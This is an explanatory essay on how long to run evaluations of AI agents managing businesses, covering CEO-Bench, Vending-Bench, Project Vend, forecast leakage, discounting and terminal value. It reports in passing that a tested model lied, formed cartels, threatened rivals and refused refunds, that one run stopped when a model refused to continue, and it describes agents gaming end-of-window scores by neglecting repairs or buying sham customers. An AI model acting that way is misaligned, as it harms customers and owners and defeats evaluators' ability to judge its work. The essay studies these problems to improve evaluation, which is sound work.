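Five runs are too few to rank the models below Astra. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than the uncertainty in either average. Astra's lead of $4,333 has a t-statistic of about 1.8 if the ± figures are standard errors, and about 4 if they are standard deviations between runs.

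The closing date also affects what a sensible agent does in its last weeks. Andon Labs tells the agents that unrealised profits don't count, so stock left unsold on the last day adds nothing to the score. Suppose an agent has 15 days left and can spend $300 on drinks that will bring in $500 over the next 60 days. The purchase would earn the business $200. But only about $125 of the sales would arrive in time, so buying the drinks would lower the agent's score by $175, and an agent that understands the rules will let the machine run empty instead.

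### 500 days of a software company

*CEO-Bench*, which researchers at Princeton University published in June 2026, puts more time between decisions and their results. An agent runs a fictional software subscription company for 500 simulated days, making decisions every week. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The score is the cash left at the end.

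The agent pays for advertising, development and support immediately, but much of the benefit comes later:

- Research projects finish after a random delay and improve the product by a random amount.
- Customers' satisfaction depends on past service as well as today's, so they may stay for a while after the service gets worse. They review their subscriptions only on billing dates.
- Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, especially when they cancel. A worse reputation brings in fewer new customers, and the damage can spread to related groups of customers.

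The agent has to infer customers' satisfaction and budgets from sales records, cancellations and simulated social media posts. Competitors also improve their products, which raises customers' expectations.

The researchers compared the models with a simple program that uses no language model. It fixes its prices, concentrates on one group of customers and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. The comparison changed sharply between the earlier results, which The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports, and the version of July 2026:

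| | Earlier results | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, best run | $47.2 million | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.5, best completed run | $21.3 million | $33,000 |
| Fixed program | $15.8 million | $15.8 million |

Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all beat the program in the earlier results, but even Fable 5's best run fell short of it in the later ones. The program's score stayed the same, so the part of the market it deals with probably didn't change. The difference could come from parts of the simulation that the program never touches, such as negotiations with large customers, or from the way the researchers ran the models. Fable 5 also didn't earn the $47.2 million entirely by itself. The Decoder reports that one of Fable 5's three runs stopped when the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in the other two.

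Luck could also explain part of the change, since each model had only three runs. In the earlier results, GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two. Reporting a model's best run favours erratic models. A model that succeeds a third of the time has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but an owner who uses it gets only one attempt.

All three runs also used the same random seed, the number that determines a simulator's chance events, so they show how much a model's own behaviour varies but not how the model would do in a different market. Opus 4.8's best run in the earlier results cost $213 in model fees. At that rate, one run in each of 20 different markets would be affordable, at about $4,300 in total.

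The fixed program isn't a fair stand-in for a competent manager. The researchers tried 24 versions of it in the same simulated market and reported the best, but a real manager couldn't go back and start again with the winning strategy. The program also chose its advertising channels from the simulator's own table of which ones work, while the agents had to learn this from their sales. Its result still suggests that a model may not need much strategy to reach $12.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since July.

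### Where the counting stops

An early closing date can be misleading. In the best GPT-5.5 run in the earlier results, cash fell from $1 million to about $430,000 by day 30 as the model paid for advertising, development and computing capacity. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a 57% loss, but the run ended with $21.3 million. In Vending-Bench 2, the same model's average balance grew fairly steadily, so an early reading would have been a better guide to the final balance.

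Scoring a run midway can mislead in the opposite direction. In the July results, GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through a run, but the only run it completed ended with $33,000. These may be two different runs. If so, the first never reached day 500, presumably because the company went bankrupt. Either way, a score taken near the peak would have missed the collapse.

Even at day 500, final cash leaves out the revenue a business would earn later. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with $11.3 million and no customers. In the earlier results, Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway, cut its spending and finished with $27.8 million. That was $6.5 million more than GPT-5.5, which kept its customers throughout its best run. An estimate of terminal value would include the subscription revenue GPT-5.5 would have earned after day 500.

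The models also did poorly when *CEO-Bench* shortened the whole job from 500 days to 50. Only GPT-5.5 made a profit in the earlier results for this version, and no model did in the later ones. This counts against the idea that the models fail only because 500 days is too long to plan for. But an agent that lost money in the short version might have made investments that would have paid off by day 500.

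The researchers also looked for early signs of a good run. Each week, they asked the agents to predict their cash four weeks ahead. In the earlier results, the more successful models made smaller errors in their first four forecasts. An evaluator could check these forecasts after about eight weeks, long before the final score is available. However, a link across a few models in one simulated market is weak evidence for using forecast accuracy as a substitute for the final score.

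### When the simulator gets a delay wrong

Somebody has to decide how quickly simulated customers react. In *CEO-Bench*, a customer's satisfaction each day is

S(today) = λ × S(yesterday) + (1 − λ) × (today's quality − the quality expected at today's price)

The designers choose λ. If it is 0.9, half the effect of a bad day fades in about a week. If it is 0.99, that takes about ten weeks. An agent that neglects its customers would therefore look bad much sooner with λ at 0.9.

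Agents A and B show how a mistake of this kind can reverse a verdict. A gains $3,000 a month until customers and machines react, then loses $1,000 a month, while B loses $2,000 a month until then and gains $2,000 a month afterwards. Suppose a simulator's designers wrongly assume that customers and machines take 12 months to react instead of four:

| Result after two years | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
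|---|---|---|---|
| Real branches (4-month delay) | −$8,000 | $32,000 | B, by $40,000 |
| Simulator (12-month delay) | $24,000 | $0 | A, by $24,000 |

Repeating the simulation a thousand times would only make the wrong answer more precise. A short real trial wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because a simulator with a four-month delay and one with a 12-month delay make the same predictions for the first four months.

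The company can instead try different delays and see when the ranking of A and B changes. If the delay is D months, A's two-year total in thousands of dollars is 4D − 24 and B's is 48 − 4D. The totals are equal when D is 9. The company therefore only needs to know whether customers and machines react in less than nine months, which it may be able to learn from its records of past price rises and breakdowns.

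The Princeton researchers similarly varied the strength of competitors. By default, competitors match a randomly chosen 20 to 50% of the company's accumulated improvements. Weaker competitors made the task much easier, and removing them made it easier still. Whether an agent appears ready to run a company thus depends partly on a number the researchers chose. They also used a single quality score for the product and left out legal compliance, security and fundraising.

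The software that connects a model to the simulator also affects the results. The researchers mostly used a minimal program that let the agent run commands and edit files. When they ran Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, two popular coding tools, both models acted much less often and did worse. The researchers suspect the cause was the tools' instructions, which were written for software engineering. A company should therefore test the whole system it plans to use, since the same model may perform differently with other software.

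Using a language model to play suppliers or customers makes a simulation more flexible but can introduce other errors. The Princeton researchers criticise Vending-Bench because a simulated supplier may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. Their own test uses fixed rules for almost everything, which avoids this weakness but limits the agents to situations that the rules cover. Training with simulated hindsight, where a language model simulates what happens after a conversation, has the same weakness as the simulated supplier.

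A simulation that leaves out consequences can also make bad conduct look profitable. According to Gizmodo's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, Andon Labs called Claude Opus 5 the best AI capitalist it had tested, but added that the model lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. A real company that did these things might face fines or lawsuits years later, but a one-year simulated bank balance includes such costs only if the designers make them fall within that year.

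### A real shop

Real deployments can expose what a simulator leaves out. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop's value fell from about $1,000 to below $800. The agent did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let customers talk it into discounts.

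In the original, simulated Vending-Bench, the slightly older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had turned $500 into about $2,200 on average. The contrast suggests that the simulation was too easy, although the tests differed in more than realism. The office's customers could chat with the agent, and many were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to make it misbehave. One month in one shop is also a small sample. But a short window would have been enough to reveal some of the mistakes, since selling an item below cost loses money on the day of the sale.

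Andon Labs used what it learned from its real vending machines to make the second simulation harder, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and costly refunds. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer Claude models with better tools had largely ended the real shop's loss-making weeks. Because both the models and the tools changed, this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Success in a simulation doesn't guarantee real sales. GPT-6 Astra leads the simulated year of vending, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in the 77-hour contest between AI-run businesses. That contest was too short to show that the simulator is wrong. A better check would compare the simulator's prediction for the first three days, or the first month, with the real business's results over the same period.

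### Replaying the past

An evaluator can replay a real market from the past instead of inventing one. The agent receives the prices, news or company records that existed on a past date and makes a decision, which the evaluator scores by what happened next. Five years of decisions may then take only hours to test.

Replayed time can give misleading results because a language model's training data may include the outcome. Suppose a model launched in 2026 manages a replayed portfolio from January 2020. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by about 34% between 19 February and 23 March that year. If the model uses information about the crash from its training data to sell beforehand and buy back at the bottom, it ends up with about 50% more money than someone who held the index, and that gain from a single event can look like years of skill.

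Small amounts of leakage also matter. A forecaster that remembers the answers to 20% of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest at random will get about 60% right. On 500 questions, that is more than four standard errors above chance. The result looks highly significant even though the forecaster can't predict anything, and adding more questions makes it look even more significant.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before their training data ended, but not from afterwards. They argue that you can't tell from a correct forecast about the earlier period whether the model reasoned well or remembered the answer. Telling the models to ignore anything after a given date did not solve the problem. Hiding names and dates didn't either, because the models could often work out the company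 and period from a few details.

Removing names can also improve a model's performance. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had a model judge news headlines with and without the companies' names. In the period covered by the training data, trading on the anonymous headlines did better, though it should have done worse if leakage were the main influence. They conclude that the model's general impression of a company had distracted it from the news, and that this hurt performance more than any memory of later prices helped.

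So leakage doesn't always raise a score, but success in a replay is still much harder to trust than failure. If the two trading agents that Li and colleagues replayed over two decades had beaten a buy-and-hold strategy, leakage would have been an obvious alternative explanation.

Web access can also leak information from after the replayed date. Even if a search is limited to pages published before that date, a page's text may have been updated since, and the ranking of results may reflect what became important later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) discusses these problems. A fixed archive saved at the time is safer than a live search with a date filter, but it doesn't remove what the model already learned in training about later events.

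Testing only on events after the training data ends removes most of the risk that the model already knows the outcomes, but it also gives up much of the time saved by replay. If a model's data end in January 2026, an evaluator in December 2026 can replay at most 11 months. A two-year replay isn't possible until January 2028. The stated end date can also be misleading if later rounds of training added newer material.

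Some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date, as in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025). These models contain no information about later events, so they are useful for studying whether old news predicted old prices. They are less useful for evaluating an agent that a company wants to use, because that agent runs on a different and usually much more capable model. Private records are usually a better choice for the company.

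Unlike a simulator, even a replay without leakage is limited to records of what followed from the decisions people actually made. A small investor can assume that buying 100 shares wouldn't have changed their price. But if a replayed agent raises a shop's prices by 10%, the records can't show which customers would have left. The evaluator must then estimate their reaction, which turns the replay into a simulation.

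### Forecasts that come due on different dates

*ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2024) avoids leakage by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. It can't shorten the wait for those events, but it produces useful scores from each question as early as possible.

Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and weather records. A forecaster may have to give the probability that a figure will be higher after a week, a month, three months and so on, up to ten years. Each forecast is scored when its date arrives. The evaluator gets the one-week results quickly and can later check whether a model that did well on those also does well over a year.

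The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many stay open for months or years. Until the answer is known, ForecastBench scores a forecast against the site's current crowd estimate. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the crowd later puts it at 60%, the model's provisional Brier score is (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01. If the event doesn't happen, the final score is 0.49.

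Keeping the unresolved questions in the score prevents a bias that is easy to miss. Consider 100 questions that ask whether something will happen within two years. Half of the events will happen, at times spread evenly over the two years. After one year, 25 have happened and none of the other 75 has been ruled out, so every resolved question has the answer yes. By then, a well-informed crowd would give each remaining event a chance of one in three. Here are the Brier scores of two forecasters who gave the same answer to every question at the start:

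| Forecast | After one year, resolved questions only | After one year, with crowd estimates | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Lower scores are better. After one year, the overconfident forecaster looks almost perfect if only resolved questions are counted. Using the crowd estimates already puts the better forecaster ahead. The provisional scores are lower than the final ones because a crowd's probability is less extreme than a yes or a no. This makes them more useful for comparing forecasters than for predicting final scores.

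A crowd estimate is still a surrogate for the actual outcome. Until that outcome is known, provisional scores based on the estimate penalize a model for using information the crowd has missed. They also reward a model for copying the crowd, as long as the crowd's opinion stays the same.

Models also join ForecastBench at different times, so they answer different questions. The benchmark now adjusts for this by estimating each question's difficulty. Suppose one model scores 0.10 on questions where forecasters average 0.12, and another scores 0.18 on questions where they average 0.22. The first has the better (lower) raw score, but the second beat the average by more.

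The adjustment can't supply long-term results that don't exist yet. A model that joined a month ago has final scores on the one-week and one-month questions and almost none on longer ones. A company that wants forecasts for two-year contracts should look separately at scores on two-year questions, because an overall average would mostly reflect the questions that came due first.

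## How should value that arrives after the window closes be counted?

ForecastBench gives unresolved questions a provisional score instead of leaving them out. A business also has unfinished results when the window closes, such as customers who will keep paying and machines that will soon break down. An evaluator who counts only cash values all of these at zero.

Suppose two agents each run a company for a year. Company X ends with $2.4 million and no customers. Company Y ends with $2.0 million and customers who will bring in $100,000 next month and 10% less each month after that. Those customers will bring in $100,000 ÷ 0.1 = $1 million in total, before costs and discounting. Counting that revenue raises Y's value to about $3 million and puts it ahead of X. Two models' best runs in *CEO-Bench*, the simulated software company, also ended with cash and no customers.

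### Why a known end date rewards neglect

Suppose a $1,000 repair saves $100 a month. The repair takes ten months to pay for itself, so an agent scored on cash over a 12-month window gains from it only in the first two months. After that, the agent scores at least as well by letting the machine deteriorate. Training staff, answering complaints and paying refunds also cost money now and protect income later, so the incentive to neglect them begins long before the final week.

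Contracts between governments and companies can create the same incentive. Under Britain's private finance initiative, companies built roads, schools and hospitals and maintained them, usually for 25 to 30 years. Most must then hand them over to a public authority. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020), these companies can pay their investors more by cutting maintenance in the final years, especially if the repairs would cost more than the penalty for skipping them. Of nine surveyed authorities that had taken over such assets, four were unhappy with their condition. The sample is small, and the survey can't show how much of the poor condition was due to the contracts' end dates.

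### Discounting and the effective horizon

Simply adding up Y's future revenue counts a dollar next year the same as a dollar today. An evaluator can give later money less weight by multiplying each result by a discount factor γ once for every month of delay. With a monthly factor of 0.95, $100 counts as $95 if it arrives in a month and about $54 if it arrives in a year.

If a decision yields the same value every month indefinitely, the share of the total discounted value that arrives after month n is γⁿ, where γ is the monthly discount factor. Even when γ is 0.95, which discounts late results heavily, a one-year window would miss 54% of that total.

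A common rule of thumb, which Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, also use, is

effective horizon = 1/(1 − γ)

The effective horizon is 20 months for a monthly discount factor of 0.95 and 100 months for 0.99. Results beyond the horizon still matter, because with a factor of 0.95, 36% of a steady stream's discounted value arrives after month 20.

The choice of discount factor can change which agent scores higher. Agent A, which cuts maintenance and raises prices, ends up $40,000 behind agent B after two years without discounting. If neither agent's decisions have any effect after that, A scores higher at any monthly discount factor below about 0.90.

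Raising the discount factor γ doesn't always favour the same option. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, one choice gives a reward of 10 immediately. The other gives nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ². That is more than 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range the 50 is discounted too heavily, and above it the later loss cancels most of the gain.

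The choice of factor depends partly on facts. Money has a borrowing cost, and a business with a 5% chance of closing each month has a reason to use 0.95. But it also depends on a value judgement about how much later benefits matter, and governments disagree about that. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) explains a change in US guidance on regulation that replaced yearly discount rates of 3% and 7% with 2%. The budget office withdrew the new guidance in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*). Two months later, the office's director also restored the 1992 guidance on federal programmes (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

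A benefit of $1 million in 30 years is worth $552,000 today if discounted at 2% a year, but only $131,000 at 7%. The choice between these rates matters much less over two years, when the benefit keeps 96% of its value at 2% and 87% at 7%. A monthly discount factor of 0.95 is equivalent to a yearly rate of about 85%, so an evaluator would need a strong reason to use it.

An agent that forecasts poorly has reason to plan less far ahead. *POMRL* (2022) describes how a planner with an inaccurate model of the world can do better by using a lower discount factor than its evaluator uses. The evaluator doesn't have to value late results less just because the agent can't predict them well.

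### Has the task ended, or only the observation?

Company X's agent was right to run down the customer base if the company was going to shut down anyway when the window closed, but if the company will carry on, the agent has destroyed something valuable. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction for training, where developers often stop a run after a fixed number of steps. The limit may be part of the task, as in a timed game, or just a convenient place to stop.

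In one toy problem, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump. Jumping earns 1 but lands the agent in a trap where it loses 1 at every later step. If the task really has a time limit, the best plan is to jump on the last step, and the agent can learn this only if it knows how much time is left. A simulated hopping robot that was given the remaining time similarly learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

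When the task continues beyond the limit, Pardo and colleagues add an estimate of what the final state is worth:

value = discounted rewards before the stop + γⁿ × estimated value of the final state

where n is the number of steps until the stop. This is called bootstrapping. In the toy problem, with a factor of 0.95, being in the trap is worth −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20. Jumping on the last step is then worth 1 − 0.95 × 20 = −18 instead of 1.

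With this correction, the hopping robot trained on runs of 200 steps but learned to keep going for at least a million. Short training runs can therefore produce good long-term behaviour if the estimates of the final state's value are reliable. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting runs from varied situations so that the agent learns what many different states are worth. A business agent whose training never includes a second year has little basis for such estimates.

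Standard software now makes the same distinction. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why Gymnasium, a widely used reinforcement learning library, reports "terminated" and "truncated" separately. Only a truncated task has future value. Reaching a deadline that is part of the task counts as termination, and the agent should be able to see the time remaining. In July 2022, only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on a popular training method handled the distinction correctly. The foundation's *Handling Time Limits* marks the old formula as incorrect, although its *Deep Dive* on a related feature still lets developers skip the correction and accept the error.

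Practice is less settled for language-model agents. Developers often train them by comparing several attempts at the same task, without estimating what an unfinished attempt is worth. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) doesn't train the model on attempts that hit a length limit, but still counts them when comparing the others. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that excluding such attempts stabilized training for an earlier coding agent but caused SWE-Master's own training to collapse. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), notes that any method that stops attempts early must specify how to count them. Only one of the methods it covers was tested for how often it stopped attempts that would have succeeded (2.7%).

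### Adding a terminal value

An evaluator can make a similar correction by adding a terminal value, the estimated worth, at the end of the window, of results still to come. If the first monthly payment after the closing date is C, later payments grow by g a month and the monthly discount rate is r, then

terminal value = C/(r − g)

A discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to r = 1/0.95 − 1, or about 5.3%. Y's payments shrink by 10% a month, so g is −10%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

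| Assumptions about Y's customers | Terminal value | Y's total | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments shrink 10% a month, no discounting or costs | $1,000,000 | $3.00 million | Y |
| The same, with a discount factor of 0.95 | $655,000 | $2.66 million | Y |
| The same, with costs taking half the revenue | $328,000 | $2.33 million | X |
| Payments shrink 20% a month, factor of 0.95, no costs | $396,000 | $2.396 million | X, by $4,000 |

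Counting terminal value therefore requires a forecast, which a cash score avoids. The evaluator must be able to defend that forecast, because someone could choose the first row to make Y win or the third to make X win. The evaluator also has to predict late results from early ones, which involves all the difficulties of using surrogates.

The forecast can outweigh everything the evaluator has observed. *Valuation Fundamentals* (Décaire and Graham, 2024) examined 78,509 reports in which financial analysts valued companies. On average, the terminal value made up 71% of the total, and the share was higher when the analysts forecast fewer individual years or used a lower discount rate. The analysts typically assumed long-run growth of 1.5% to 3% a year. With a discount rate of 8%, raising the growth assumption from 1.5% to 3% increases the terminal value by 30%.

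Décaire and Graham found little sign that analysts used this freedom to reach a price they wanted by adjusting growth and discount rates together. When an analyst's growth forecast rose by one percentage point, the discount rate changed by only about 0.02 points. This is mildly reassuring about human forecasters, but an AI agent can game the formula without choosing any of its inputs.

Suppose the evaluator adds $500 to an agent's score for each customer it has on the closing date. The agent could pay strangers $200 each to sign up in the final week and gain a net $300 from each, even if they all leave a month later. Counting only customers who have paid for at least three months would prevent this, but it would give the agent less reason to win genuine customers near the end of the window.

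A narrower terminal value leaves less room for dispute. For example, the closing charge in SMB Bench, the simulated produce wholesaler, covers only 28 days of lost demand. However, it ignores any damage that lasts longer.

### Hiding or randomising the end date

An agent that doesn't know when the window closes can't time its neglect of later value to that date. Repeated games offer some evidence on whether knowing the date matters. In these games, each player can cooperate or take advantage of the others, and nobody can retaliate after the last round. When people know the end date, their contributions to a shared fund fall to near zero as it approaches, according to *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*.

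Some language models behave similarly. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites a benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models stopped cooperating in the last round of a fixed-length game. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also found that cooperation declined as the remaining time shrank. But the smaller open models that Teo tested did not change their behavior in the last round, even when the instructions pointed it out.

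In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) hid from the models when a 15-round game would end, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round. This fits the idea that hiding the date helps, though there was no comparison game with an announced end.

If the window's closing date is hidden from an agent, the score still leaves out value that arrives later. An agent that neglects repairs from the first day scores higher than it should, and an agent may guess the date from the company's reporting calendar. Hiding the date during training can also mislead the agent if runs stop without a terminal value. The same situation then sometimes leads to more rewards and sometimes to none, and Pardo and colleagues show that the agent learns an inaccurate average of the two.

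The evaluator can instead end the trial at random, for example with a 5% chance at the end of each month, which makes the average window 20 months. A result in month 13 then counts only if the trial is still running after 12 months, which has a 54% chance. On average, the score is the same as with a monthly discount factor of 0.95, so the evaluator still has to choose how much late results count.

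A high chance that a game will end soon can itself make an agent more short-sighted. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemini switched to never cooperating when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. OpenAI's model didn't, and it became more forgiving when the chance rose from 10% to 25%.

Random endings also add noise. If a trial of agents A and B has a 5% chance of closing each month, there is a 40% chance that it closes within ten months, while A is still ahead. Averaging over many simulated trials removes this noise, but a company with two real branches can run the trial only once. Fréchette and Yuksel compare ways of running repeated games in the laboratory, including one with a fixed number of discounted rounds before the random ending begins. If the company guaranteed 18 months in this way, B would be ahead whenever the trial closed.

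### Correcting the score later

An evaluator can also publish a provisional score on the closing date and correct it as the business's later results arrive. If Y's payments shrink by 20% a month instead of 10%, the evaluator can replace the forecast with what the customers paid.

The correction may come too late to be useful, because the owner may already have given the winning agent more branches. If the owner has replaced the agent, its successor's decisions also affect the later results. A good successor might win back neglected customers and make the first agent look better than it was.

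Correcting a score later also discourages neglect only if something still depends on the final score. In the National Audit Office survey, 35% of authorities said their main way to make a contractor finish repairs was to withhold part of its monthly payment. Once the contract ends, they have few options. More than a third of authorities expected formal disputes, mostly over how much repair work the contractor owed.

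A company that buys an agent from a vendor could similarly hold back part of the fee until the later results are in. The amount has to exceed what the vendor gains from neglect, since losing $30,000 won't deter a vendor that saves $50,000 by skipping a repair. The company also needs records of the condition of its machines and customer accounts at the start and end of the window. Half of the British authorities kept no register of their assets, and without one it is harder to prove that a contractor let the assets deteriorate.

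Tracking has to stop eventually, and an agent that knows the new date can push costs past it too. Each extra month also adds noise and baseline error. Tracking for a limited period can still test a terminal value. If the evaluator records the forecast and its assumptions on the closing date, anyone can later compare them with what the customers paid. After several comparisons, the evaluator will know whether the formula tends to overvalue the customers that agents leave behind.

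## How can an evaluator set the window for a particular agent?

The best window depends on how quickly an agent's decisions pay off, how accurate the baseline is and how many separate decisions the evaluator can average. An evaluator can estimate all of these before a trial starts:

1. Name the outcome that matters. For a purchasing agent, this might be the profit on each contract after shortages and returns. The price it negotiates is only part of that.
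2. Estimate the payoff curve, preferably from similar decisions that people made in the past.
3. Estimate the noise and the baseline error by scoring past periods in which no agent was at work.
4. Choose the main window and a few earlier checkpoints, and preregister them.
5. Report the running total at every checkpoint as well as at the end, with any terminal value on a separate line.

### Learning the payoff curve from past decisions

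Programmes that help unemployed people find work show how much payoff curves can differ. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), in *What Works?*, reviewed more than 200 studies of such programmes and sorted the results by the time since people had finished. Card and colleagues give the share of estimates that showed a statistically significant benefit:

| Type of programme | Within 1 year | After 1–2 years | After more than 2 years |
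|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 35% | 54% | 67% |
| Help with job search | 53% | 63% | 43% |
| Subsidised private jobs | 37% | 65% | 88% |
| Subsidised public jobs | 32% | 25% | 27% |

Job-search help looks better than training in the first year and worse after two years. It gets people into work quickly but teaches them little. People on a training course often stop looking for work, so they start out behind and catch up later if the skills are useful. Training therefore has a payoff curve like that of agent B, which spends on repairs and on keeping customers.

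But the columns contain different studies, so part of the change could come from which programmes researchers followed for longer. To check this, Card and colleagues looked at programmes with results for more than one period. The effect of training on employment rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points between the first period and the second, while the effect of job-search help rose by only 0.3. For subsidised private jobs, the average effect across all studies rises from 1.1 points to 21.1, but the few programmes with repeated measurements show no rise. The evidence for training is better, although only 13% of its estimates come from randomised experiments.

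A company can build a payoff curve from its own records in a similar way. It aligns past decisions by the number of months since each was made, subtracts a baseline and averages the running totals. It should use only decisions it can follow for the whole period, so that every point on the curve is an average over the same decisions. It should keep different kinds of decision separate, since a price rise and a repair pay off at different speeds.

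The first months of the trial are a poor substitute for these records. Suppose an agent's contracts have gained an average of $4,700 after three months. If the gains will eventually average $12,000 and 63% of that arrives in the first six months, the average will be about $7,600 at month 6. If they will eventually average $21,300 but arrive half as fast, it will be about $8,400. Random variation could easily hide this $800 difference, even though one eventual average is nearly twice the other.

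Past human decisions, like surrogates, can mislead if the agent gets its results by different means. The company should treat the old curve as a first guess and compare it with the agent's results at each checkpoint.

### Weighing the three errors

A simple model made for this text, with invented numbers, shows how an evaluator can choose the main window. Suppose that an agent signs 50 supplier contracts, and that each will eventually earn $12,000 more than the contract a manager would have signed. In thousands of dollars, the expected squared error of the average score after T months is

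[12 exp(−T/6)]² + (0.2T)² + 9T/50

The terms stand for the three errors:

- Truncation error: 12 exp(−T/6) is the part of the gain that hasn't arrived yet. It starts at 12 and shrinks by 63% every six months, which is what a time constant of six months means.
- Baseline error: the baseline is wrong by $200 per contract every month, always in the same direction, so the mistake grows to 0.2T.
- Noise: unrelated events typically move each contract's monthly result by $3,000. The variance is 3² = 9 for one contract in one month. It adds up over T months, and averaging 50 independent contracts divides it by 50.

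| Window | Truncation | Baseline | Noise | Total squared error | Typical error per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 53.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 53.9 | $7,300 |
| 6 months | 19.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 22.0 | $4,700 |
| 12 months | 2.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 10.6 | $3,200 |
| 18 months | 0.4 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 16.6 | $4,100 |
| 24 months | <0.1 | 23.0 | 4.3 | 27.4 | $5,200 |

The total is lowest, at about 10.5, with a window of 11 to 12 months. The exact length matters little, because any window from 10 to 13 months keeps the total at 11 or below. But a two-year window is worse than a six-month one here, even though nearly all of the gain has arrived by two years.

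The best window moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Best window |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| No baseline error | 17 months |
| Baseline error of $400 a month | 8 months |
| Gains arrive half as fast | 17 months |
| One contract instead of 50 | 5 months |

A single contract is too little evidence for a reliable judgment, even with the five-month window in the last row. The typical error would still be about $8,600 on a true gain of $12,000. Waiting longer would add noise faster than it reduced truncation error, so the evaluator needs more contracts or has to accept that the question can't be settled from the record.

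The formula adds the squared truncation and baseline errors separately, which is correct on average if the baseline is equally likely to make the agent look better or worse than it is. If the evaluator knows which way the baseline is wrong, it is better to fix the baseline. When two agents share the same baseline, its error cancels out of the comparison, so a longer window may be better for choosing between them. The formula also ignores the losses from keeping a bad agent while the trial runs.

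The example assumes that gains only grow. For agent A, which cuts maintenance and raises prices, truncation error gets worse until month 4, so the evaluator would have to use A's own payoff curve in the first term. The same assumption makes it risky to stop early and scale up the score. An evaluator who trusts the example's curve could stop at six months and divide the score by 0.63, the share of the gain that should have arrived by then. This gives a squared error of only about 6.3 if the curve is right, but it amounts to adding a terminal value, and with a curve like A's it would magnify an early gain that is about to turn into a loss.

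### When longer follow-up changed the verdict

Heart surgery does patients serious harm before it helps them. In the STICH trial, doctors randomly assigned 1,212 patients with narrowed coronary arteries and weak hearts to bypass surgery plus medicines or medicines alone. *Coronary-Artery Bypass Surgery in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (Velazquez, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reported the results after a median of 56 months. *Coronary-Artery Bypass Surgery in Patients with Ischemic Cardiomyopathy* (Velazquez, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reported on the same patients after a median of 9.8 years.

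| Follow-up | Deaths with surgery | Deaths without surgery | Verdict on mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22 (4%) | 7 (1%) | Surgery worse |
| 56 months | 218 (36%) | 244 (41%) | No significant difference |
| 9.8 years | 359 (59%) | 398 (66%) | Surgery better |

The surgery group had more total deaths for over two years. But the verdict changed between about five and ten years mostly because the estimate became more precise. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates with and without surgery, barely moved, from 0.86 to 0.84. Its 95% interval narrowed from 0.72–1.04 to 0.73–0.97 because the later analysis included 757 deaths, compared with 462 in the earlier one. If the ratio had stayed at 0.86, the extra precision alone would have lowered the P-value from 0.12 to about 0.04. Velazquez and colleagues attribute the change both to the additional deaths recorded and to an effect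 that lasted and perhaps grew.

In the contract example, late months add little except noise and baseline error, since most of the gain has already arrived. In STICH, the benefit of surgery continued, so later deaths added evidence of it. Random assignment also provided a comparison group, so there was no estimated baseline that could drift. An evaluator can use a much longer window when a trial has both a continuing benefit and a randomized comparison group.

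The STICH researchers originally planned to follow 2,000 patients for about three years. When enrolment went slowly, they changed the plan to about 1,200 patients, followed for about five years and until at least 400 had died. An evaluator can similarly require a minimum number of events, such as 200 contract renewals, before the window closes. Before anyone had revealed the treatment groups or reported interim results, the researchers also decided to extend the follow-up by five years, so a disappointing first result can't have been their reason.

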